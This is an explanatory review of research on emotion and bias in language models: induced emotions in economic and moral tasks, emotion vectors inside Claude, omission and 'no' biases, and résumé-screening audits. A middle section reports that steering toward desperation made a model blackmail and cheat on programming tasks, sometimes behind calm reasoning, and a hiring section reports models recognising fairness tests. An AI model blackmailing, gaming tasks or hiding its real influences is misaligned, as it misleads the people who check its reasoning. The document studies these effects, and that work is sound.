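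It isn't clear whether disgust makes people reject more offers. Tak and colleagues rely on experiments in which it did, but Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, use experiments in which disgusted people accepted more. They gave eleven models an emotion in the prompt before a series of games, and all eleven accepted fewer offers when the English prompt specified disgust. This matches the human results that Tak and colleagues use, but is the opposite of those used in *EAI*.

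In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give away and the other has no say. Mozikov and colleagues and Tak and colleagues both expect sadness to increase giving. In Mozikov and colleagues' English-language tests, sadness increased giving in six models and reduced it in the other five, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In Tak and colleagues' later tests, it increased giving in all the models that reasoned before answering, whether it was induced by a prompt or by steering. Results without reasoning mode were mixed, so reasoning may partly explain why the later results matched the expected effect more closely, though the two studies also used different prompts.

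Mozikov and colleagues found that anger and fear made models, especially larger ones, betray their partner more often in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while happiness made them cooperate more. In a game where players contribute tokens to a shared pot, anger and disgust made the commercial models more likely to keep their own tokens and benefit from what others contributed.

In studies of welfare decisions, sad people tend to allocate more assistance and angry people less. Language models did not follow this pattern when Tak and colleagues asked them whether public assistance should go up or down in cases such as that of a patient recovering from pneumonia who needs $225 for home oxygen. In Qwen3-4B, prompting had no reliable effect, while steering towards either sadness or anger increased assistance. Anger often increased it in other models too.

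Tak and colleagues suggest that the anger vector mixes anger at a person with moral outrage on that person's behalf. This is plausible for the oxygen case, where the patient has done nothing to deserve anger. But when two emotions that should have opposite effects push a model the same way, the steering intervention may be the cause, rather than the emotions.

In one of the most consistent effects across models, they supported public policy proposals, such as a 1% rise in a city's sales tax, more under induced sadness than under induced anger. This held whether the supporting argument described sad consequences, such as elderly people without heating, or infuriating ones, such as fraud. People who enjoy thinking hard are instead more persuaded by arguments that match their emotion. The models responded like people who don't enjoy thinking hard, even though one of them, Qwen3-4B, wrote out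 its reasoning first.

### Blame and moral judgement

Tak and colleagues studied legal blame using short cases of negligence and wrongdoing. In one, a salesman sells a used car he knows has a hidden defect, and the buyer later pays $1,000 to repair it. Steering Qwen3-4B towards anger made it recommend harsher punishment, as anger does in people.

With reasoning mode on, steering models towards anger tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment. With it off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. The Olmo 3 models often responded weakly or inconsistently to angry prompts but shifted considerably under steering, so a model that seems immune to an angry prompt may still be sensitive to anger in its activations. Accountability instructions weaken anger's effect on blame in people, and they would be easy to try on a model.

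The moral cases included cruelty, cheating and acts that disgust people without obviously hurting anyone, such as a man eating his dog after a car has killed it. Inducing disgust, through either a prompt or steering, made Qwen3-4B condemn the acts more. The model still condemned acts more strongly when it rated them as more harmful.

One theory holds that disgust makes people judge acts more harshly by making the acts seem more harmful. The results fit that theory, but they also fit a simple change in the decision criterion. The correlation between harm and condemnation can't distinguish these explanations, though mediation analysis could help. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark is disputed.

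Mozikov and colleagues' results look more clearly like a change in criterion. Under negative emotions, two Llama 2 models became worse at recognising acceptable acts and much better at recognising wrongful ones, because they tended to label every act as wrong. A test with only wrongful acts would have made negative emotion appear to improve the models' moral judgement.

The emotions of the person being judged can also affect a model's moral judgement. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a few words of emotion to first-person accounts, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less.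 Remorse, unlike the other negative emotions, made the models rate acts as more acceptable.

A reader might reasonably judge a remorseful narrator more kindly, since remorse suggests that the narrator knows the act was wrong. But the human raters in the study showed no such systematic shifts, which suggests that the models gave too much weight to a single word.

Saim and Jiang also tested for effects other than leniency, using groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, someone expects a boyfriend to take them to dinner because it's their anniversary, or because they cheated on him. Adding emotion reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. All four claims in a group received the same emotion, so a model that only became more lenient would have kept them in order. The reversals suggest that the worst-affected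 models became less able to tell good claims from bad ones, though some reversals could be noise where the original ratings were close.

### Stereotypes

Stereotyping matters more than general harshness for decisions about individuals. If anger makes a model rely on stereotypes, the extra suspicion falls mainly on members of certain groups, even when the evidence against them is no stronger.

In an early study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) seemed to show that induced emotions could change how models judge people. They placed passages of about 100 words before questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer was that there was no way to know. The researchers used a standard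 anxiety questionnaire to measure how anxious each passage made a model. Across the six models that answered the questionnaire consistently, passages that produced higher anxiety scores led to slightly more biased answers.

But compared with no passage, neutral passages, including one about the invention of the chocolate chip cookie, raised measured bias about as much as anxious ones, so most of the increase came from including any passage at all. The neutral passages began with a request for a fact the model knew. Coda-Forno and colleagues think this may have encouraged the model to answer as if its knowledge were being tested.

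The measure of bias was also imprecise. A model counted as biased whether it named the grandfather or the grandson, so the score reflects willingness to answer without evidence more than stereotyping. GPT-4 and Claude 1, which were less than half as biased as the others, didn't show the link with anxiety. OpenAI had accidentally included the test questions in the model's training data, so GPT-4's result doesn't show that better models resist the effect.

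Tak and colleagues' task separates evidence from stereotype more carefully. In one case, a professor accuses a student of adding a section to an exam after getting it back. Two facts support the professor and two support the student. Another sentence encourages suspicion or trust, for instance by mentioning that the student is on academic probation for missing deadlines. The model then rates how likely it is that the student cheated. Since the facts are balanced, the ratings show how much the extra sentence influences it.

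In people, anger tends to increase reliance on such cues and sadness tends to reduce it. In Qwen3-4B, neither emotion had a detectable effect, whether induced by prompting or steering. This is good news, but the test measures only changes caused by emotion. A model that always distrusted students on probation would also show no effect. Probation also differs from race or gender as a cue because it reflects the student's past behaviour.

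Tak and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that anger and sadness affect people by changing how carefully they think, but a model in reasoning mode deliberates every time, so emotion has little to change. If so, the effect might return when reasoning mode is off. The second is that safety training has taught models to ignore emotional cues. The wider results favour the second explanation, because no model family showed much sign of the human pattern, including the models that answered without reasoning.

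Reasoning mode could still affect how much a model stereotypes even when no emotion is induced. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced some biases on a word-association test, in which models match labels such as "White" and "Black" with words such as "joyful" and "horrible". A model that passes a stereotyping test in reasoning mode might therefore fail it after an employer turns reasoning off to save money.

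## Where in a model's training and internal workings do these effects come from?

Language models seem to learn how emotions affect people mainly from human writing. Later training as a chatbot changes how they use that knowledge and adds some new biases. The wording of a prompt can then bring out either what they learned from human writing or the biases added later.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of wording in that text. If writers usually make frightened characters cautious, a model will learn to follow fear with caution. Sofroniew and colleagues add that representing the emotions of the people in a text can help a model predict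 it, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one.

In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. Post-training often rewards answers that human raters prefer, and Bini and colleagues conjecture that this feedback also shapes models' economic preferences.

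A single answer can depend on the prompt, pretraining and post-training together. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, the emotion came from the prompt. The model had presumably learned in pretraining that frightened people avoid gambles, and in post-training to follow instructions.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed look inside a model is Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions, had Claude write 1,200 short stories about each one, and computed emotion vectors from Claude's activations on those stories.

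Sofroniew and colleagues then checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The model's early layers showed no systematic difference, but in later layers, which combine the number with the rest of the message, the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose. The user sounds happy in both versions, so the increase did not reflect the user's mood. They interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation.

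The vectors are also arranged roughly as people arrange emotions. They differ most in how pleasant the emotion is, and next most in how intense it is. But these two dimensions account for only 41% of the variation between vectors, and they leave out certainty and control, which are thought to explain why fear and anger affect people differently. A vector that mostly represented unpleasantness might push choices the same way whatever its label. This may be one reason why steering Qwen3-4B towards either sadness or anger increased welfare assistance, though nobody has tested this.

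To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked Claude which it preferred in every pair, in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A larger gap between two scores means that the higher-rated side wins more often. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

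To test whether the vectors influence the choices or only correlate with them, the researchers split the activities into two halves, added an emotion vector while the model read the activities in one half, and ran the comparisons again. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the stronger a vector's original correlation with preference, the more steering with it moved the scores.

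This is good evidence that the vectors influence choices, but it's unclear what they change. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model reads "format data into tables" might make it dislike an ordinary task, or might make the task seem hostile. The researchers also compared how strongly the model favoured answering A or B without letting it reason first, so the scores describe an immediate preference.

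In tests of misconduct, steering Claude toward "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail and to cheat on impossible programming tasks, while steering it toward "calm" made both less likely.

Some of these findings extend beyond Claude. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model from Meta, and again found emotion vectors that responded to changed quantities and correlated with the model's preferences.

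### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found nothing in Claude's activations like a human mood that lasts for hours. The emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent her grief, and they may switch back to emotions relevant to the assistant's own role when the story ends. Vector activity just before Claude began its reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

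Emotional material can still affect later answers, because the model refers back to earlier parts of the conversation as it writes. If a lender processes many applications in one long conversation, an angry exchange with one applicant could affect how the model judges the next, even if the model has no continuing mood. It is unclear how large this effect would be. In Ho and colleagues' gambling game, an angry scene at the start had little effect on average, possibly because dozens of newer results had become more relevant to the next choice.

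None of this is evidence about whether models feel anything, and the comparison with human emotion is loose. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* points out that neuroscientists find variable patterns of brain activity for the same human emotion, whereas Claude's representations of emotions are consistent and discrete.

### Emotion that leaves no trace in the reasoning

Steered emotion did not always show in Claude's written reasoning. In the programming tests, reducing the "calm" vector led to more cheating, with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating just as much, but in some cases Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional language, and the reasoning seemed composed and methodical.

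A loan officer might read a model's reasoning to check why it rejected an applicant. Panicked language would be a useful warning, as when the steered Qwen3-8B wrote that it was shaking. But a calm tone doesn't rule out emotional influence, so the officer also has to check whether the stated reasons support the rejection. Even that check could fail in a borderline case, where a model can give defensible reasons for either decision.

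The researchers added these vectors artificially, at strengths they chose. Their results show that hidden influence is possible, but not how often an upsetting document or an angry customer causes it in ordinary use.

### A preference for doing nothing

Some biases in moral advice seem to come from post-training. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The comparison used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

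In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. People also tend to prefer harm that results from inaction to equal harm that results from action, which psychologists call omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so avoiding rule-breaking doesn't explain their answers.

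In the other problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but this too depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. In questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

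A second experiment reworded the dilemmas and found another bias, a tendency to answer "no" whatever "no" meant. A third found the same bias in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. On these dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models. A manager who asks such a model "Should I report my colleague?" and later "Should I keep quiet?" could get "no" both times.

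This tendency isn't limited to moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models, like human survey respondents, tend to agree with whatever they are asked. It reports that they lean towards "no" instead, whether or not "no" expresses agreement. Rewriting neutral English A/B questions as yes/no questions increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

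This habit of answering "no" is easy to mistake for omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer, and the model must decide whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model must decide whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" both times never acts, so the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

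The share of these double "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. It was lower in the larger model of each family tested. For Llama 3.1, it was 49% in the small version and 11% in the large one. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time, so its low share of double "no" answers partly reflects the opposite inconsistency.

Lee and colleagues count every pair of "no" answers as omission bias, but a model that tends to say "no" whatever the question would give the same answers. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second version would distinguish omission bias from this tendency, because doing nothing would then require a "yes". The rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because the researchers kept only cases on which models prompted to follow different moral philosophies disagreed. The average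 rate was about 30% for these cases, compared with 17% for a random sample of the full set.

Not all chatbots favour inaction, either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people but kills one. GPT-4o recommended pulling it 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 99.2%. Every request asked whether to pull the lever, so the result can't distinguish a preference for acting from a preference for answering "yes".

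### Is pretraining or chat training responsible?

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, another was also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, so Cheung and colleagues conclude that both probably come from chat fine-tuning.

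The pretrained version is weak evidence by itself because it hasn't learned to answer questions. If its answers were close to random, "yes" and "no" would balance out and it would look unbiased. Centaur is a better comparison because it was trained to answer experimental questions as people do. Its results suggest that the biases come from something specific to chat training, not from fine-tuning in general. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that Centaur also matched human behaviour much better than ordinary assistant models, even on tasks outside its training. But Cheung and colleagues traced the biases in only one model family, and they didn't identify which part of chat training causes them.

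Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own set of instructions and on the other model's. They repeated this three times with different random settings and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from the instructions. A comparison using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the same conclusion.

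The pretrained models showed little bias before fine-tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo scored 0.00 and T5 scored 0.03 for one form of belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. After their original fine-tuning, they scored 0.53 and 0.39. For the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes, fine-tuning moved T5 up to 0.17 and OLMo down to −0.13. Itzhak and colleagues explain these results by saying that pretraining creates a latent bias and fine-tuning brings it out, but they infer the latent bias and don't measure it directly.

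The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning is needed for a bias to appear and the pretrained model affects which biases appear. They also tested different things. Itzhak and colleagues compared one set of instructions with another, so their comparison could miss a bias that any chat training produces, such as a tendency to say "no". OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, and any of these differences could explain why models built from the same pretrained model resembled each other.

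Emotion vectors seem to follow a similar division. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's vectors came from pretraining, and that post-training made some, such as "broody" and "gloomy", more active and others, such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", less active. Whether this change affects Claude's decisions about loans or job applicants is unknown.

### Applying a theory or altered processing?

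Tak and colleagues borrow two accounts of how people understand each other. In theory-theory, an observer predicts what a frightened person will do from general rules, such as "fear makes people cautious". In simulation, the observer enters a similar mental state and sees what choice results. For a model, the question is whether it reasons about how emotional people choose or whether the emotion alters its own processing.

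Prompted emotion mostly fits the first account. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a model prompted to be afraid calculates that a gamble has the higher expected value, then refuses it because the user wants it to show fear. Steering is harder to explain that way. Prompted disgust lowered Qwen3-4B's buying prices, as disgust does in people, but steered disgust raised them. If both had activated the same theory of disgust, the prices should have moved in the same direction. The steered result also differs from how people behave, so altered processing need not be human-like.

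A third possibility is that the vectors represent situations rather than emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method used to derive Claude's vectors can't distinguish emotions from the situations that usually accompany them. Stories about frightened people are generally also stories about danger, so a "fear" vector could represent danger, in which case adding it would make the model treat its circumstances as dangerous. The Tylenol result fits this explanation just as well, since a larger overdose is more dangerous. So does Zhou's experiment, in which a fear vector made a model more willing to call damaged buildings unsafe.

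One test would be to ask an unsteered model how a frightened or sad person would choose, then compare its prediction with the choices it makes when steered toward the same emotion. The most useful cases are those where the actual human effect would surprise most people. If the steered model reproduces an effect that the unsteered model can't predict, it probably isn't applying a theory of how emotions affect choices. If its choices match a wrong prediction, it is more likely to be applying one.

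Researchers could also leave a fear prompt in place and subtract the fear vector. If the model then stopped avoiding gambles, the prompt's effect would depend on that vector. But the model may need the concept of fear to reason about frightened people, so researchers would have to check that it could still predict what frightened people do. If it could, and it no longer avoided gambles, that would be strong evidence for altered processing.

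The result may be less clear-cut than that, because Claude uses the same vectors for its own replies and for characters in stories. Anthropic's summary compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. A system trained to predict what characters do next may use much of the same processing to work out how a frightened person would choose and to choose that way itself.

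Separating the effect of emotion from that of the situation requires stories in which the two don't match. Researchers could build one vector from stories about people who are terrified in safe places, such as a passenger on a routine flight, and another from stories about people who stay calm in real danger, such as a surgeon in a war zone. If only the second vector made a model more cautious about loans or damaged buildings, the earlier "fear" effects would probably have been responses to danger rather than to fear.

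## What biases appear when models screen and rank job applicants?

The order in which a language model reads two résumés can affect its choice more than the applicants' names do. Audits have also found gaps by race and gender, but the favored group varies by model, and the gaps are mostly small in recent chat models.

Employers can use a model at several points in hiring. A recruiter might ask it to summarise each application, score each out of 100, give a yes or no on whether to interview each applicant, or compare finalists two at a time. Some employers chain these steps, so that another model or a manager reads only the first model's summary. A model that treats applicants equally in one of these formats can still treat them unequally in another.

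### One résumé under two names

A counterfactual audit of hiring changes only the name on a résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model acted as a hiring manager, read one profile at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

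An auditor might give a model the profile of an applicant with a business degree and two years' experience as an office assistant, first under the name Emily and then, in a separate conversation, under the name Lakisha. The pair adds nothing to the gap if the answers match, but counts once in favour of the White name if the model says yes to Emily and no to Lakisha. One pair proves little, because any small change might alter the decision on a borderline applicant, so auditors need thousands of pairs.

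GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The White name won 953 of these and the Black name 443, which makes the gap in callback rates

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, each side should have won about 698. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers, measures how far the result is from an even split:

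χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The name made no difference in 94% of pairs, but with a gap of this size, a group of 10,000 Black applicants would get about 212 fewer interviews.

### When order beats quality

A model screening résumés should respond to an applicant's qualifications but not their name. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested both. For each of 14 jobs in India, they generated a résumé with all the required qualifications, then made versions that lacked one to three of them or added one to three that the employer preferred but did not require. For a software engineer, one version omitted experience with SQL, a database language, and another added experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Experts in the relevant fields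 agreed with the intended ranking of the résumés in about 80% of comparisons.

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the résumés in six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

In the two-résumé format, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The reported advantage of coming second was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time, and Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win. Some of these failures may have been ties, which the format allowed, but a tie is also a wrong answer when one applicant is better qualified.

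The ranking format had a similar problem. The researchers tried all 24 orders of four résumés, and the model was most likely to rank the strongest résumé highest when it came last. If hiring software loads résumés alphabetically, an applicant called Young could have an advantage over one called Allen in every comparison. Because surnames are not spread evenly across ethnic groups, this bias could also favor some groups over others.

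Listing a favoured candidate last would not help with every model. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five other models rank four candidates at a time. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place, a much weaker effect that comes from a single check. The two audits tested different models and used different instructions, so it isn't clear whether the models or the instructions caused the reversal.

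Judging résumés one at a time avoids the order problem but creates others. The table shows how the four models in Roy and colleagues' audit responded when three required qualifications were removed from a résumé, and which score best separated the résumés each model would shortlist from those it would reject.

| Model | Jobs where it shortlisted the weaker résumé less often (of 14) | Jobs where it scored the weaker résumé lower (of 14) | Best cutoff score | Accuracy of that cutoff |
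|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 | 53 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 73 | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 | 56 | 98.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 | 73 | 79.9% |

MiniMax-M3 gave the software engineer an average score of 72.0 with the three qualifications and 59.5 without them, but it shortlisted both versions every time, so an audit of only its yes-or-no decisions would have missed the difference.

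The same score also means different things in different models. A résumé with a score of 60 is above the cutoff for MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra but well below it for the other two. An employer that switched models and kept the same pass mark would interview different people for the same job. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even the best cutoff often failed to match the model's yes-or-no answers.

The models also weighted qualifications differently. In the software job, removing the SQL experience lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. Removing evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fitted score by 2 points. With the checklist, which should make such errors visible, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

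### Summaries that are fair on average

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied hiring systems in which one model summarises a résumé for another to judge. They gave each of 1,073 synthetic résumés eight names, one for each combination of gender (two) and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Four models summarised the résumés for real job postings, producing 982,656 summaries. In each summary, three sentences reported facts from the résumé and a fourth evaluated how well the applicant suited the job.

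Changing the applicant's name had little effect on the facts, and average emotional tone differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The evaluative sentence changed more, but only in a minority of cases. For one applicant to a chief executive job, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. A program that measures agency, or how far a text presents someone as taking the initiative, scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1. The wording differs less than the scores do, so the program may exaggerate some of the changes.

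Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by having GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. The table gives the results for summaries written by Gemma.

| Judge | Material | Average gap between highest and lowest of the eight scores | Résumés with a gap of 2 points or more | Pairs of names with different outcomes at a pass mark of 6 |
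|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The last column comes from comparing every pair of the eight names. If six versions of a résumé pass and two fail, 12 of the 28 pairs contain one pass and one fail, so the rate for that résumé is 43%. If all eight pass, the rate is zero.

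Some racial groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges were given the résumés. When the judges were given only the evaluative sentence, this gap disappeared with GPT-4o-mini and became negligible with Gemma. This is most likely because the applicant was no longer identifiable, as 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name and none used "he" or "she". However, scores for the same résumé varied more from name to name than before.

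An audit that compares only average scores can miss cases where changing the name on a résumé changes the result. Suppose one applicant's résumé scores 7 under a White name and 5 under a Black name, while another's scores 5 and 7. The average is 6 for both sets of names, so the audit finds no gap. But at a pass mark of 6, each applicant passes under one name and fails under the other. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. It is closer to random error than to systematic bias, though it still harms applicants who would have passed under a different name.

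Roy and colleagues similarly found that surnames from historically disadvantaged Indian castes and tribes made no significant difference to scores overall. But GPT-OSS-120B gave a weakened software résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although the full résumé had scored 85 under both. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the results, and some had the opposite gap, so the examples show how far individual scores can diverge but not how often.

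The change of name only partly explains why the summaries differ. Nghiem and colleagues also generated each summary twice under the same name. In 72–88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the evaluative sentence, rerunning the model under the same name did too. Most of the instability therefore involves résumés whose summaries vary even under the same name. In GPT-4o-mini's summaries, a new name produced large changes hardly more often than a rerun did.

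Adding the factual sentences back made the scores about as stable, on average, as those for the résumé itself. Scores remained less stable for the tenth of résumés whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency. With the full summary, 15.2% of these still had a gap of 2 points or more, compared with 7.2% when the judges read the résumé and 33.9% when they read only the evaluative sentence. Nghiem and colleagues describe this as anchoring, because the evaluation influenced the score even when the facts were available. The term fits loosely, since an anchor usually comes first and the evaluative sentence came last.

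### Why audits disagree about race and gender

Audits of racial and gender bias reach different results partly because they test different kinds of model. The best-known figure comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which found that three embedding models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of cases. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers rather than writing answers, and an employer can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description.

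Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés and selected the 10% that most closely matched each job description. They then tested whether each group's names appeared equally often among those selected. They ran 27 tests, one for each of three models in each of nine occupations. White names had a statistically significant lead in 85.1% of the tests, though this figure doesn't measure the size of the lead. Men's names led in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%.

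In a later article for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. This wording is imprecise because the experiment found that Black men's names never had a significant lead over White men's, which doesn't mean the models never selected them.

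The result also depends on how common the names are. The White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, which is roughly the ratio of the two groups' US populations. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names led in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The embedding models may therefore have been responding more to how common a name was than to race. Black applicants could still be at a disadvantage, because their names would often be the rarer ones in a real applicant pool.

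Of the 13 chat models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested, none significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, though two of those gaps were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. Of the 12 of these models with gender results, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

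Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is their only model from before 2024, and other evidence on models of that generation is inconsistent. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

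Other audits of chat models also found an advantage for women. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reports that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Averaging results by race can therefore hide a disadvantage for Black men, because an advantage for Black women can offset it.

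Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points between Black and White names, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points on a five-point scale. To check that their method could find a bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The method measured a half-place gap almost exactly but could not reliably detect gaps of a tenth of a place or less.

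Roy and colleagues' results with American names show that a finding about one current model may not apply to another. Nemotron-3-Ultra produced 29 significant differences between groups defined by ethnicity and gender, and the other three models produced none. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

Models can also easily recognise some audits as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model the same application under four names, it tied all four every time. It also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked in a separate conversation what these requests were for, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They may have tied the applications because they recognised a test, or simply because the text was otherwise identical. Rankings of applications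 that also differed in quality are better evidence, because the models identified those requests as a fairness or bias test only 2% of the time.

The wording of a job posting can matter as much as the applicant's identity. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explicitly stated each candidate's race and asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job. Some postings used inclusive language, while others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite employers links to exclusion.

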